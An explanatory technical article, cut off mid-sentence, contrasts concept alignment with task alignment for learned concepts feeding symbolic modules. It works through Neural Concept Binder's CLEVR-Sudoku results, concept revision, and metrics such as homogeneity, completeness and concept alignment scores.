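# Concept alignment and task alignment: judging learned concepts that feed a symbolic task

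## What are learned concepts, and what are the two ways of judging them?

Learned concepts are those that a machine-learning model extracts from raw input such as an image. They can be judged by concept alignment and task alignment. Concept alignment measures how well they agree with the concepts people use, so that a person who inspects them is not misled about what the model picks out. Task alignment measures how well they serve a given symbolic task, in which a program uses explicit rules, search or logic to compute answers from them. The more reliably those answers are right, the more task-aligned the concepts are. A model can do well by either standard and badly by the other.

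Researchers define "concept" in several ways that fit together fairly well. *Neural Concept Binder* (Stammer et al., 2024) borrows a definition from psychology, in which a concept is "the label of a set of things that have something in common". The things may be whole images (pictures of parks), objects (birds) or properties of objects (the colour of a bird). *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) more precisely defines a concept as a set of descriptions paired with a set of objects, where the objects are all those that satisfy the descriptions and the descriptions are all those that the objects share. "Red" paired with every red thing in view can be a concept, but not if the set of objects also includes a white egg. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) does not require a label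 and defines a concept as any function that gives each input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). Under this definition, a model can have a concept for which people have no word, or one whose name does not fit it.

### From a grey cube to an answer

CLEVR is a collection of computer-generated scenes with solids in three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials. A CLEVR picture of a large grey cube contains only pixel values. A concept encoder, the learned part of the model and usually a neural network, maps those pixels to concept values. In the system of Stammer and colleagues, the encoder first turns each object into blocks of real numbers, with different blocks meant to capture different properties, and then replaces each block with the label of the nearest stored cluster. The cube becomes a short row of symbols such as C4 and K5, where the letter stands for the block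 and the number for the cluster.

A name like "K5" doesn't describe what the symbol stands for, so somebody has to look at images that receive the symbol to find out. In one trained model, inspecting the symbols that mattered for large grey cubes showed that K5 meant "large" and C4 meant "grey", while H5 covered red objects as well as grey ones.

The row of symbols then goes to a symbolic module, which computes the answer. A fixed symbolic module uses rules and symbol names that somebody wrote in advance, such as "if grey and cube, pick it up". A fitted symbolic module learns from examples what the encoder's symbols stand for. For instance, a decision tree can learn from rows of symbols and the right answers that C4 goes with one answer and C7 with another, without any names for the symbols.

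Two families of models follow this plan. One is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which first predicts named concepts and then predicts the label from them alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a CBM that predicts ten clinical variables from a knee x-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and grades the severity of arthritis from those ten values. Another predicts 112 attributes of a photographed bird and uses them to choose among 200 species. The second stage was a small neural network for the knees and a single linear layer for the birds, so a CBM need not contain a symbolic module in the strict sense. The paper nevertheless reports concept accuracy and task accuracy as separate scores.

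A neuro-symbolic predictor uses logic in the second stage. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop exactly when its camera shows a pedestrian or a red light. For one image, the encoder outputs soft concept values, which are probabilities of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. A probabilistic module adds up the probabilities of every combination that requires a stop. If the two concepts are independent, the total is 1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.92. Hard concept values are yes-or-no choices (red light yes, pedestrian no), which an ordinary logical rule can use directly.

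Soft values preserve the encoder's uncertainty, and continuous encodings are generally easier to learn than discrete ones. But soft values also allow leakage, where a concept's activation carries information beyond the concept it is named after. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) uses hard values for this reason.

### Who supplies the meanings

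In supervised concept learning, the training images carry concept labels as well as the final answer. People can write these labels, or a vision-language model can produce them at less cost. In unsupervised concept learning there are no concept labels, and the encoder finds its own groupings in the images or in whatever helps with the final task. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) points out that users then have to work out for themselves what the concepts mean. Neuro-symbolic predictors often fall between the two. Their rules contain names like "pedestrian" from the start, but training usually checks only the final answer, so nobody knows in advance what the encoder will attach to each name.

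Human labels can test a learned concept only on the labelled images, and two rules for "stripes" can agree on all of those and differ on the next one. Colamonaco and colleagues argue that a concept labelled "has stripes" may depend on background cues or on a texture that happens to accompany stripes. Their position is better founded than that of De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), who write in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* that supervised CBMs always have concepts aligned with human ones.

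### Two standards and where the pair comes from

In the simplest definition, from Colamonaco and colleagues, concepts are aligned when they mean what their names suggest. This definition only works for concepts that have names. For unnamed symbols, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, describe alignment as a game of transferring names. A person has a knob for each of their own concepts, such as colour and shape, and watches the model's symbols while turning one. If turning the colour knob changes one symbol in an orderly way and leaves the shape symbol alone, the person can safely name the first symbol "colour". The result depends on whose concepts are used. "Intraepithelial" may be an essential concept to a doctor and meaningless to the patient, so an encoder can be aligned with one of them and not the other.

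Task alignment depends instead on the symbolic module and the question it has to answer. Other researchers draw similar distinctions under different names. De Santis and colleagues ask for both "completeness" (the concepts support good predictions) and "alignment" (they correspond to things people understand). Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, separate output correctness from symbol correctness. If the rules and all the symbols are correct, the answer must be correct, but a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct symbols. In their example, a network that adds two handwritten digits may classify a 3 and a 5 as two 4s and still answer 8.

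That guarantee holds only when the encoder produces the symbols used in the rules, which an encoder that invents its own symbols may not do. Task alignment is therefore not just a weaker form of concept alignment. The two terms appear together in this setting, in an appendix on implementation (A.4), where Stammer and colleagues note that their clustering method does not fix the number of clusters beforehand and may therefore represent one property, such as "gray", by several clusters. They conclude that symbolic tasks call for task alignment and that general concept alignment calls for inspecting the concepts, but the appendix defines neither term. Splitting gray into two clusters (over-clustering) does little harm to a person looking at pictures but can ruin a rule that has one symbol for gray.

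### Four encoders for one rule

In a toy case, a robot arm faces objects that are grey or red, cubes or spheres, and in light or in shadow, with all eight combinations equally common. A fixed rule makes the arm pick up an object when the symbols "grey" and "cube" are both on, and leave everything else on the table.

| Encoder | "Grey" is on for | "Cube" is on for | Matches human concepts? | Right answers out of 8 |
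|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | grey objects | cubes | yes | 8 |
| Split | grey objects in light; a spare symbol, "grey-2", is on for grey objects in shadow | cubes | yes, on inspection | 7 |
| Swapped | cubes | grey objects | no | 8 |
| Shadow | anything in shadow | cubes | no | 6 |

The split encoder passes only the human test. A person who looks through its examples will correctly call both symbols grey. But the rule contains only one of them, so the arm leaves every grey cube that is in shadow. The arm handles seven out of eight objects correctly, but it misses half of the ones it should collect.

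A fitted module, such as a decision tree, could learn to accept either symbol if it were given examples of grey cubes in both kinds of light. The same encoder would then pass both tests, so it makes little sense to call an encoder task-aligned without naming the module.

By a strict standard, the split encoder might fail on the human side as well. Marconato, Passerini and Teso allow a model to hold several copies of one concept, since a person can trace each copy back to the same source. But "grey-2" is not quite a copy of grey, because its activation depends on lighting, and their formal definition requires a symbol to stay unchanged when anything other than its own concept changes. The split is harmless by the looser standard that inspection should not mislead.

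The swapped encoder passes only the task test. The rule treats its two symbols alike, so exchanging them never changes the answer. This is a small example of a reasoning shortcut, a wrong assignment of concepts to inputs that still gives right answers under the rules. The encoder gets both symbols right on grey cubes (both on) and red spheres (both off) but both wrong on grey spheres and red cubes, so 8 of its 16 symbol values are correct. The shadow encoder gets 12 of 16 correct but gives more wrong answers, so ranking the two encoders by their symbols would reverse their ranking by answers.

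### Who needs which test

An auditor who has to say why a system acted, or what it will never do, needs concept alignment. For Bembenek and Murray's adding network, one can prove from the rule alone that the sum is at least as large as either digit. This proof covers the digits on the paper only if the network maps them to the correct symbols; otherwise, it covers only the symbols the network produced. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out that a trace of the rules is similarly limited as an explanation, because it is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not explain how the network arrived at its symbols.

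Task alignment is enough for someone who runs a solver on one unchanging task and doesn't care what happens inside it. The swapped encoder would work for that person until the rule changed. If the arm's new job is to pick up everything grey, the swapped encoder makes it collect cubes, and the score falls from 8 to 4. The faithful encoder needs no retraining, just as a network with correct digit symbols can switch from addition to subtraction by changing one rule.

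Misaligned concepts can do the most harm to people who correct concepts by hand. A radiologist may see that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the x-ray, switch the concept off and let the model grade the knee again. Koh and colleagues state that such corrections are valid only insofar as the predicted concepts align with the true ones. With the swapped encoder, an accurate correction can cause an error. Given a grey sphere, the encoder reports "cube, not grey", and the arm rightly leaves the sphere alone. If a person notices that the sphere is grey and switches "grey" on, both symbols are on and the arm wrongly picks up the sphere.

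### Other uses of "concept alignment"

The phrase has wider and quite different uses elsewhere. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use it for the goal that people and AI systems understand the world through the same concepts, and they argue that this has to come before any attempt to give AI systems human values. One of their examples is a young child who thinks a tall glass holds more juice than a short one containing the same amount. An adult will have trouble agreeing with the child on a fair division because the child does not yet have the concept of volume. They want conversation with an AI to work as it does between people, which is a much broader goal than checking the symbols for grey and cube.

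In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues use "concept alignment" to mean agreement between the internal representations of different models, or of different kinds of data such as images and text. They complain that the term is poorly defined even within their field, where some methods translate one representation into another and others try to match individual concepts one to one. Two models could agree perfectly in this sense on a concept that no person has. *GRAIL* (2026), which studies agents that learn by reward, uses the term for a training step that pulls an agent's concepts, such as "left of", towards definitions written by a language model. This sense is closer to human meaning, though the definitions come from a language model rather than from people.

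When paired with task alignment, concept alignment has a narrower sense than the one Rane and colleagues use. It concerns whether the particular symbols that an encoder passes to a symbolic module match the ground-truth concepts, which are the values a person would assign to the same input. Unlike agreement between models, it always compares a model's concepts with a person's.

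## What happens when the same learned concepts are inspected and used to solve Sudokus?

In 2024, Stammer and colleagues trained the Neural Concept Binder (NCB), the encoder that turned a large grey cube into symbols such as C4 and K5. They inspected what its symbols stood for and passed the same symbols to a program that solves Sudokus. They report in *Neural Concept Binder* that the symbols kept nearly all the information about colour, shape, size and material that the underlying encodings held. But with five example pictures per digit, the program solved on average only 55% of the easier puzzles and 27% of the harder ones, and results for both varied enormously between training runs.

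### From pixels to symbols

NCB learns in two stages, both without labels. The first uses an existing network called SysBinder to encode an image as a set of slots. The slots compete for parts of the image, so each object tends to end up in its own slot. Each slot consists of blocks, and a separate small network updates each block using a codebook of learned vectors. SysBinder is trained to rebuild the image from the blocks. This objective does not include colour or shape, but the division into blocks encourages the network to represent such properties separately.

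In the second stage, the researchers ran the trained network on images of single objects and grouped the encodings within each block using HDBSCAN, an algorithm that treats each region where points lie densely together as a cluster. Its two settings are the smallest group that counts as a cluster and the number of neighbours a point needs to be part of a dense region. The researchers tried nine values of each and kept the combination with the best score on a measure of cluster density, which does not depend on whether a cluster matches anything a person would name.

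For every cluster, they then stored an average encoding (a prototype), some typical members (exemplars) and the cluster's symbol. These entries form the retrieval corpus. To encode a new object, NCB takes the object's encoding z in each block j, finds the stored encoding e that minimises the distance d(e, z), and assigns the symbol stored with e to that block. This reduces the object from 2,048 real numbers to a row of at most 16 symbols.

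The clusters far outnumbered CLEVR's total of 15 colours, shapes, sizes and materials. Most blocks had up to 20 clusters on CLEVR-Easy, a simpler version in which only colour and shape vary, and up to 50 on the full version. A few blocks had far more, and some of these encoded an object's position, which varies continuously and so has no natural clusters.

### Looking at the symbols and editing them

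A person can find out what a symbol like H5 stands for in four ways. In implicit inspection, the person looks at examples that receive the symbol. In comparative inspection, they compare examples of two symbols, which helps explain why an object received H5 and not H1. In interventional inspection, they replace one block of an object's encoding with a stored encoding of another symbol and have the network draw the result. When the researchers did this with block 2 of one model, the object's shape changed, but it stayed the same when they swapped in a different exemplar of the same symbol. In similarity inspection, the person checks which of the underlying continuous encodings lie close together. If they see no likeness between neighbours, the first stage has probably gone wrong.

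A person can revise the concepts by editing the retrieval corpus. For example, one model had two clusters for purple in the same block, which a person could merge by giving both sets of encodings the same symbol. A person can also delete a stray exemplar or a whole cluster, and objects then go to the nearest remaining encoding. If the clustering missed a concept, a person can add encodings for it. In a trial with one trained model, the researchers replaced the many position clusters with encodings of chosen examples of "left" and "right", and a classifier could then recover that distinction from the symbols. Merging the existing clusters into the same two groups also worked.

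None of these edits retrains the encoder, so they cannot fix a first stage that mixes properties together. Fixing this requires fine-tuning the network. The later *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* also starts by having experts remove unwanted concepts, but then retrains the model using their feedback.

### How much information the symbols keep

Before turning to puzzles, Stammer and colleagues trained decision trees to name an object's properties from its NCB symbols, with one tree per property. With 2,000 training objects from the full CLEVR dataset, the trees averaged 97.26% accuracy, against 98.86% for trees that used SysBinder's continuous encodings. With only 20 training objects, NCB's symbols did better, at 88.57% against 79.11%. Stammer and colleagues describe NCB's accuracy as nearly constant as the training set shrinks. That description fits the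 drop on CLEVR-Easy, from 99.02% to 94.22%, better than the drop of almost nine points on full CLEVR.

Other ways of making the encodings discrete did worse. When the researchers used SysBinder's codebook entries as symbols after ordinary training, accuracy on full CLEVR was 86.22% with 2,000 objects and 49.79% with 20. When they forced the network to make hard choices from the start of training, accuracy was 36.46% however many objects the trees were given, which is the average from guessing among eight colours, three shapes, two sizes and two materials.

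Accuracy also depended on the clustering algorithm. With 20 objects, it fell to 73.52% with k-means, a simpler method. HDBSCAN's default settings gave 90.51%, slightly more than the settings the density measure had selected, so a better density score did not mean more usable symbols.

These results show that the properties can be recovered from the symbols. However, the test does little to penalise over-clustering, because when grey is split across several symbols, a tree with enough labelled examples can learn them all.

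### Sudokus with objects for digits

The researchers built a new dataset, CLEVR-Sudoku, to test the symbols on a task. Each digit corresponds to a combination of properties, such as yellow and sphere, and each filled cell contains a picture of one object with its digit's combination. The easier puzzles use CLEVR-Easy, where colour and shape give 24 possible combinations. The harder ones also use size and material, which gives 96. The combinations change from puzzle to puzzle, so each puzzle comes with 1, 3, 5 or 10 example pictures per digit. In the main experiments, 30 of the 81 cells are empty. The dataset's Hugging Face page, *CLEVR-Sudoku*, lists 6,000 puzzles in six subsets, each puzzle with exactly one solution.

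To solve a puzzle, NCB first encodes the example pictures as symbols. A decision tree learns which digit each picture's symbols represent, then assigns a digit to every picture in the grid. A conventional Sudoku solver then eliminates digits that would break the rules, tries one of the remaining digits in an empty cell, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. In the terms used earlier, the tree is a fitted module and the solver is a fixed one. Because fitting a tree involves some randomness, the researchers fitted ten trees for each puzzle and averaged the results.

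For comparison, they ran the same procedure on the true properties and on the output of a supervised encoder, a network trained with property labels for every object. With the true properties, the program solved every puzzle, even with one example per digit. For the two learned encoders, the table gives the mean and standard deviation of the percentage of puzzles solved over three training runs. The percentage of pictures assigned the wrong digit follows in brackets.

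| Puzzles | Encoder | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Supervised | 35.22 ± 5.63 (7.23) | 40.07 ± 3.76 (5.25) | 42.07 ± 3.14 (4.89) | 44.36 ± 2.54 (4.55) |
| Easier | NCB | 6.13 ± 4.42 (23.57) | 47.30 ± 33.06 (3.55) | 54.95 ± 31.86 (2.16) | 63.21 ± 27.45 (1.35) |
| Harder | Supervised | 54.90 ± 5.99 (3.78) | 69.99 ± 2.76 (1.85) | 73.92 ± 1.69 (1.52) | 77.71 ± 0.38 (1.30) |
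| Harder | NCB | 0.01 ± 0.00 (48.54) | 12.36 ± 8.46 (11.61) | 26.62 ± 18.47 (6.30) | 38.24 ± 26.97 (4.49) |

SysBinder's own discrete symbols solved no puzzles. The trees misread about 88% of the pictures, close to the 89% expected from guessing among nine digits. The same symbols did far better than guessing on the property test, so that test would not have predicted this failure.

On the easier puzzles, NCB leads the supervised encoder by 13 points at five examples, but its standard deviation across three runs is 32. Its mean and deviation imply that at least one run solved more than 73% of the puzzles and at least one solved fewer than 37%, which is worse than any of the three supervised runs can have done. Unsupervised concepts can therefore beat supervised ones here, but whether they do depends on the training run. The supervised encoder's lead on the harder puzzles is much more reliable.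 With five examples, every supervised run solved over 70% of them, and no NCB run can have solved more than 53%.

Stammer and colleagues offer an explanation for the change of order. With only two properties, several digits are likely to share a colour or a shape, so a supervised encoder that misjudges one property can confuse several digits. They suggest that NCB's extra symbols reduce the effect of such mistakes. With four properties, digits differ in more ways, so the supervised encoder's errors matter less. This would explain why the supervised encoder improved on the harder puzzles, but the researchers did not test the explanation separately, and it doesn't cover why NCB got worse.

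### One wrong cell ruins the grid

The solver takes all 51 digits as certain. A single misread picture usually makes the grid contradictory, and even when it doesn't, the finished grid will be wrong. Small error rates can therefore cause many puzzles to fail. With five examples, the supervised encoder misread 4.89% of the pictures in the easier puzzles. If these errors were independent, the program would get a whole grid right with probability 0.9511^51, or about 8%, but it solved 42%.

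The errors must therefore be concentrated in some grids, leaving others with none. This is likely because each puzzle has its own tree, and a wrong branch can misclassify every object that stands for a given digit. Each digit fills between five and six of the 51 cells on average. If a tree classified the objects for each digit either all correctly or all incorrectly, independently of the other digits, the same error rate would leave about 64% of the grids (0.9511^9) without errors. The real figure falls between these two extremes.

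If NCB's errors were independent, an error rate of 2.16% would let it solve 33% of the easier puzzles, but it solved 55%. Some of this gap comes from averaging runs with different error rates, since a run with very few errors solves almost every puzzle and raises the mean. That can't be the main reason for the supervised encoder's gap, because its error rates differed between runs by only about 0.1 percentage points.

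The supervised encoder and NCB both solved more puzzles when there were fewer clues, because each clue is another picture to misread. A person solving an ordinary Sudoku would expect the opposite. On the easier puzzles, the supervised encoder solved 39% with 71 pictures in the grid and 48% with 31, while NCB went from 50% to 65%.

Other pipelines tolerate more perception errors because they use the rules of Sudoku to correct them. *Casper* (2026) describes one for handwritten digits that recovers from almost 95% of the image network's errors, partly by enforcing the rule that no row, column or box repeats a digit. In *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025), a solver that could change the digit reader's output corrected 20% of the grids, bringing the total solved to 93.3%. Such corrections only work on mistakes that break a rule. In *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026),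 some networks consistently swapped picture classes and still satisfied every rule of 4×4 Sudoku. The CLEVR-Sudoku scores thus measure the symbols together with a solver that never corrects them.

### What it costs to split grey

Over-clustering is harmful when examples are scarce. Suppose the encoder splits grey into three clusters, and a grey object is equally likely to fall into any of them. After n grey examples, the probability that a new grey object falls into a cluster with no examples is (2/3)^n, which is 67% after one example, 30% after three and 2% after ten. An encoder with a single cluster for grey needs only one example.

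A digit that depends on several properties requires more examples. If each property has three such clusters, the chance that n examples have already shown every symbol of a new object is (1 − (2/3)^n)^m, where m is the number of properties.

| Properties that define a digit | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 50% | 75% | 97% |
| Four | 1% | 25% | 57% | 93% |

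NCB's results roughly follow this pattern. On the harder puzzles, its digit errors fell from 48.54% with one example to 4.49% with ten, while the supervised encoder's fell only from 3.78% to 1.30%. The score was perfect with true properties, which shows that one example is enough for the tree when all objects of one kind have identical rows.

The actual scores may differ from this calculation. A tree given an unfamiliar symbol still sends the object down some branch, which may be the right one. It may also be able to tell nine digits apart without all four properties, or to get the same property from another block.

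Over-clustering is probably not the only reason NCB does so badly with one example. The tree has only nine rows to learn from, each with up to 16 symbols, so any symbol that separates those nine will look useful. A symbol for an object's position could do so by accident and fail on the next picture. If so, removing irrelevant symbols should help even without merging the ones that over-clustering split.

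### Revision by GPT-4 and by a decision tree

Stammer and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up the concepts. In the first, GPT-4 inspected them. It listed the properties it found in a set of example images, then used those properties to describe up to 25 exemplars of each concept. The researchers deleted a concept if its exemplars had no property common to all of them, and merged two concepts in the same block if their exemplars shared a property.

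The second way used a simulated human, which the results label "human". The researchers trained a decision tree to predict the true properties from the symbols, read off the tree's importance score for each symbol, and deleted the symbols it hardly used. The main text describes both revisers as judging concepts from exemplar images, but the appendix shows that the simulated human worked from the importance scores and never proposed a merger. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved before and after each revision.

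| Puzzles | Concepts | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Unrevised | 6.13 ± 4.42 | 47.30 ± 33.06 | 54.95 ± 31.86 | 63.21 ± 27.45 |
| Easier | GPT-4 | 34.61 ± 43.46 | 48.25 ± 34.80 | 54.31 ± 30.85 | 61.83 ± 26.10 |
| Easier | Simulated human | 54.41 ± 37.40 | 64.00 ± 28.53 | 67.07 ± 24.83 | 70.10 ± 21.52 |
| Harder | Unrevised | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 12.36 ± 8.46 | 26.62 ± 18.47 | 38.24 ± 26.97 |
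| Harder | GPT-4 | 1.11 ± 1.19 | 16.18 ± 11.93 | 21.76 ± 15.84 | 27.75 ± 20.14 |
| Harder | Simulated human | 3.23 ± 4.55 | 36.19 ± 32.64 | 44.80 ± 35.58 | 48.97 ± 37.13 |

GPT-4's revisions raised the mean percentage of puzzles solved when there were few examples and lowered it when there were more. On the harder puzzles with five examples, the mean fell from 26.62% to 21.76%, but this drop is well within the variation between runs. The large gain on the easier puzzles with one example is just as uncertain, because the standard deviation is greater than the mean. At least one run must have solved more than half of the puzzles after revision, and at least one must have solved fewer than 10%.

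The researchers attribute the losses to GPT-4's inconsistent descriptions, which led to too many deletions and merges. On the full version of CLEVR, GPT-4 caused many more deletions than the simulated human did. The deletion rule, like the Sudoku score, is harsh because many answers must all be right. If GPT-4 named an object's colour correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 25 exemplars of a grey cluster right only 28% of the time, and a single error would get the cluster deleted unless its objects had something else in common. These results are for the GPT-4 of 2024, and a current vision-language model might well describe the same pictures more consistently.

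The simulated human raised the means throughout, most strikingly from 6% to 54% on the easier puzzles with one example. This shows that the useful symbols were already present among many that hindered the tree, but not what a person could achieve by looking at exemplars, because the simulated human had access to the true properties, which NCB never had. Since nobody explicitly merged clusters, the result also supports the idea that irrelevant symbols were part of the problem, although deleting a cluster can merge others indirectly by moving its objects to a neighbour.

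In a further variant, the researchers used similarity inspection to screen out models whose first stage looked faulty. On the harder puzzles with five examples, this raised the mean after simulated revision from 44.80% to 66.69%, not far below the supervised encoder's 73.92%. But the new mean leaves out one of the three runs, while the supervised mean includes all three. The published means and deviations imply that the three runs solved about 88%, 45% and 1% of these puzzles, and the screening removed the one at 1%. On the easier puzzles, the runs solved about 97%, 68% and 36%, and the screening removed the one at 68% and kept the one at 36%.

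### What a person read off the symbols

The best evidence about human inspection comes from a different task, classifying images from the CLEVR-Hans3 dataset. A neural network rather than a symbolic module chose the class from NCB's symbols. Its accuracy was above 95%, about the same as with supervised concepts. For one trained model, the researchers computed which symbols contributed most to each class, looked up examples of those symbols, and described the result in words.

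| True rule for the class | What the important symbols stood for | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Large, gray cube | gray (three symbols); red or gray; large | "A large gray object" |
| Small, metal cube | cube; small (four symbols) | "A small cube" |
| Large, blue sphere | sphere; blue (two symbols); small or blue; blue, green or purple | "A blue sphere" |

Each reading is sensible but leaves out one property. This need not be a fault of the concepts, because the network only had to tell three classes apart, and a large grey object can't belong to either of the other two, whatever its shape. The reading may correctly describe the network's rule, even though that rule would accept a large grey sphere. But the researchers counted a symbol as important only above a fixed threshold, so the network may also have used shape more weakly.

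The first row also shows how people cope with untidy symbols. The symbol for red or grey objects would fail as a concept for grey if inspected alone, but it causes no confusion next to three symbols that are clearly grey.

Finding the grey symbols also helped correct for biased training data. In another experiment, all the large cubes in one class were grey during training but could be any colour in the test. The network scored 99.22% on images with the same bias as its training set and 79.29% on images without it. Setting the grey symbols to zero and retraining the classifier reduced this drop more than penalising the classifier for relying on them.

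### Later attempts to make the concepts more reliable

Part of NCB's instability probably comes from SysBinder. In *LinSlot*, Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026) compared SysBinder with their own method, which finds the objects first and then their properties. Their method varied less between training runs. On CLEVR-Hard, another version of the images, even SysBinder's best run had trouble changing an object's size without affecting anything else. They measured how well the encodings separated properties but did not try the Sudokus, so it is unknown whether the gain would carry over to a solver.

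The move from computer-generated scenes to photographs also brought a simpler final stage. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025), from the same institutions in Darmstadt, notes that earlier object-based concept models had only handled synthetic images. It uses pretrained models to find objects and concepts in photographs, and a linear layer to predict the label. One of its tests has ten classes defined by logical combinations of objects, such as an animal together with traffic, but the linear layer learns to classify the images without applying those rules.

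A third approach uses some concept labels instead of none. Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026), in *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning*, supplied concept labels for between 1% and 15% of CLEVR's training images and passed the learned concepts to several reasoners. With the stronger of their two image networks, average concept accuracy rose from 77.1% at 1% of labels to 93.8% at 15%. The accuracy of a logic-based reasoner on five yes-or-no rules rose much less, from 93.9% to 96.9%. A decision tree using the same concepts stayed at about 68%.

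With 1% of the labels, one of the comparison encoders named colours correctly only 12.1% of the time, no better than guessing among eight. The logic-based reasoner still scored 95.9% with that encoder's concepts, although three of the five rules mention a colour. It may have done so by answering "no" every time, which is usually right if few scenes satisfy a rule. That strategy wouldn't work on CLEVR-Sudoku, where an encoder that can't tell colours apart will almost never get all 51 cells right.

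## How is agreement with human concepts measured?

When an encoder's outputs have names, researchers can compare them directly with human labels. An encoder that learns its own symbols has no output called "colour", so someone must decide which human concept to compare each symbol with before computing a score. No single measure detects every fault in a symbol. It may be wrong for some objects, cover only part of the concept it stands for, carry information about other concepts, or respond to the wrong part of the image.

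### Named concepts and labels

Concept accuracy is the share of predicted concept values that match the labels. With N images and k concepts, it is the number of matches divided by N × k. Rare concepts can make this figure misleadingly high. If 5% of the birds in a set of photographs have a crest, an encoder that always predicts "no crest" scores 95%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the encoder's accuracy on crested birds and its accuracy on crestless birds. The same encoder gets 0% of the crested birds and 100% of the crestless birds right, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

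Both measures need a correct label for every concept in every test image. They also can't distinguish concepts that nearly always occur together. Concept labels are highly correlated in the bird dataset often used to test CBMs, so an encoder can predict one attribute from another and still match most labels. Marconato and colleagues also consider concept accuracy insufficient for detecting leakage. Activations of 0.96 and 0.99 both count as "yes", so accuracy misses any information carried by the difference between them.

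### Clusters that have no names

Suppose a test set contains 90 grey objects and 90 red ones. An encoder puts all the red objects in one cluster and splits the grey ones into three clusters of 30.

One-to-one matching pairs each human concept with at most one cluster, and each cluster with at most one concept, so that as many objects as possible are labelled correctly. Red is paired with its own cluster and grey with one of its three, so 30 + 90 = 120 of the 180 objects are correct, or 67%. The other 60 grey objects count as errors even though their clusters contain no red objects.

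Homogeneity and completeness require no pairing. They use entropy (H), which measures uncertainty in bits. With C for the true colour and K for the cluster, the formulas are:

homogeneity = 1 − H(C | K) / H(C)

completeness = 1 − H(K | C) / H(K)

H(C | K) is the uncertainty about an object's colour given its cluster. Here it is zero, so homogeneity is 1. H(K | C) is the uncertainty about an object's cluster given its colour. This is zero for red objects, which are all in one cluster, and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits for grey objects, which are split equally among three. Half of the objects are grey, so H(K | C) is 0.5 × 1.58 ≈ 0.79 bits. The entropy of the clusters, H(K), is 1.79 bits, so completeness is 1 − 0.79/1.79 ≈ 0.56.

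A decision tree given a few labelled examples from each cluster nevertheless recovers the colour perfectly. The table compares this clustering with two extreme ones.

| Clustering of the 180 objects | Homogeneity | Completeness | One-to-one accuracy | Decision-tree accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey in three clusters, red in one | 1 | 0.56 | 67% | 100% |
| Everything in one cluster | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
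| A separate cluster for each object | 1 | 0.13 | 1% | 100% on these objects, guesswork on new ones |

The scores differ because they measure different things. Homogeneity measures whether a person could give each cluster one colour name that is correct for all its members. Completeness measures whether all objects of one colour share a symbol. One-to-one accuracy comes closest to measuring how well the symbols would work for a fixed module whose rules contain one symbol for grey. The tree's accuracy shows what a fitted module could learn.

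The frequency of each colour also affects some of these scores. With 900 red objects instead of 90, one-to-one accuracy rises to 94% and completeness to 0.75, although the encoder treats grey exactly as before. Balanced accuracy under the same matching stays at 67%.

One-to-one matching can be too strict when a model has far more learned concepts than people have labelled. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) studied this with sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations as combinations of a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary. It used the concept directions of a CBM as a stand-in for human concepts. Its coverage score measures how much of those directions the dictionary can rebuild by adding its own directions together. A second score, R², measures how well a linear formula predicts the CBM's activations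 from the autoencoder's.

They then ran the same tests on untrained dictionaries with random directions. On bird photographs, with a standard image network (ResNet-50), coverage was 0.65 for the random dictionary and only 0.25 for the trained one. R² was correctly higher for the trained dictionary, at 0.96, but it was still 0.85 for the random one. A large enough set of arbitrary features can contain the information in a human concept without any single feature representing that concept. High decodability should therefore be compared with that of an untrained encoder before it is treated as evidence of alignment.

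### Extra information inside a concept

Some encoders represent each concept by a vector, which gives extra information more room. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), by Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, introduced such a model together with a concept alignment score. To compute the score for one concept, one clusters the test images by that concept's vectors, calculates the homogeneity of the clusters with respect to the concept's labels, and repeats this for many numbers of clusters. The final score is the average over all cluster counts and all concepts:

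CAS = mean over i and ρ of [1 − H(cᵢ | Πᵢ,ρ) / H(cᵢ)]

Here cᵢ is the label for concept i, and Πᵢ,ρ is the division of that concept's vectors into ρ clusters. Computing the score requires concept labels but no threshold for turning a vector into "yes" or "no". The score leaves out completeness, so splitting grey into three tight groups does not lower it. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because when clusters contain only two images each, even random vectors give a homogeneity of about 0.5 for a concept present in half of the images. Clusters of one image always give 1.

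Nor does the score penalise a vector for carrying information about other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, proposed two scores that do. For the oracle impurity score (OIS), one trains a small network to predict each true concept j from each learned concept i alone. The quality of each prediction is its AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These values form a table, π(learned). A second table, π(true), contains the same values for predictions made from the true label of concept i. The score compares the two:

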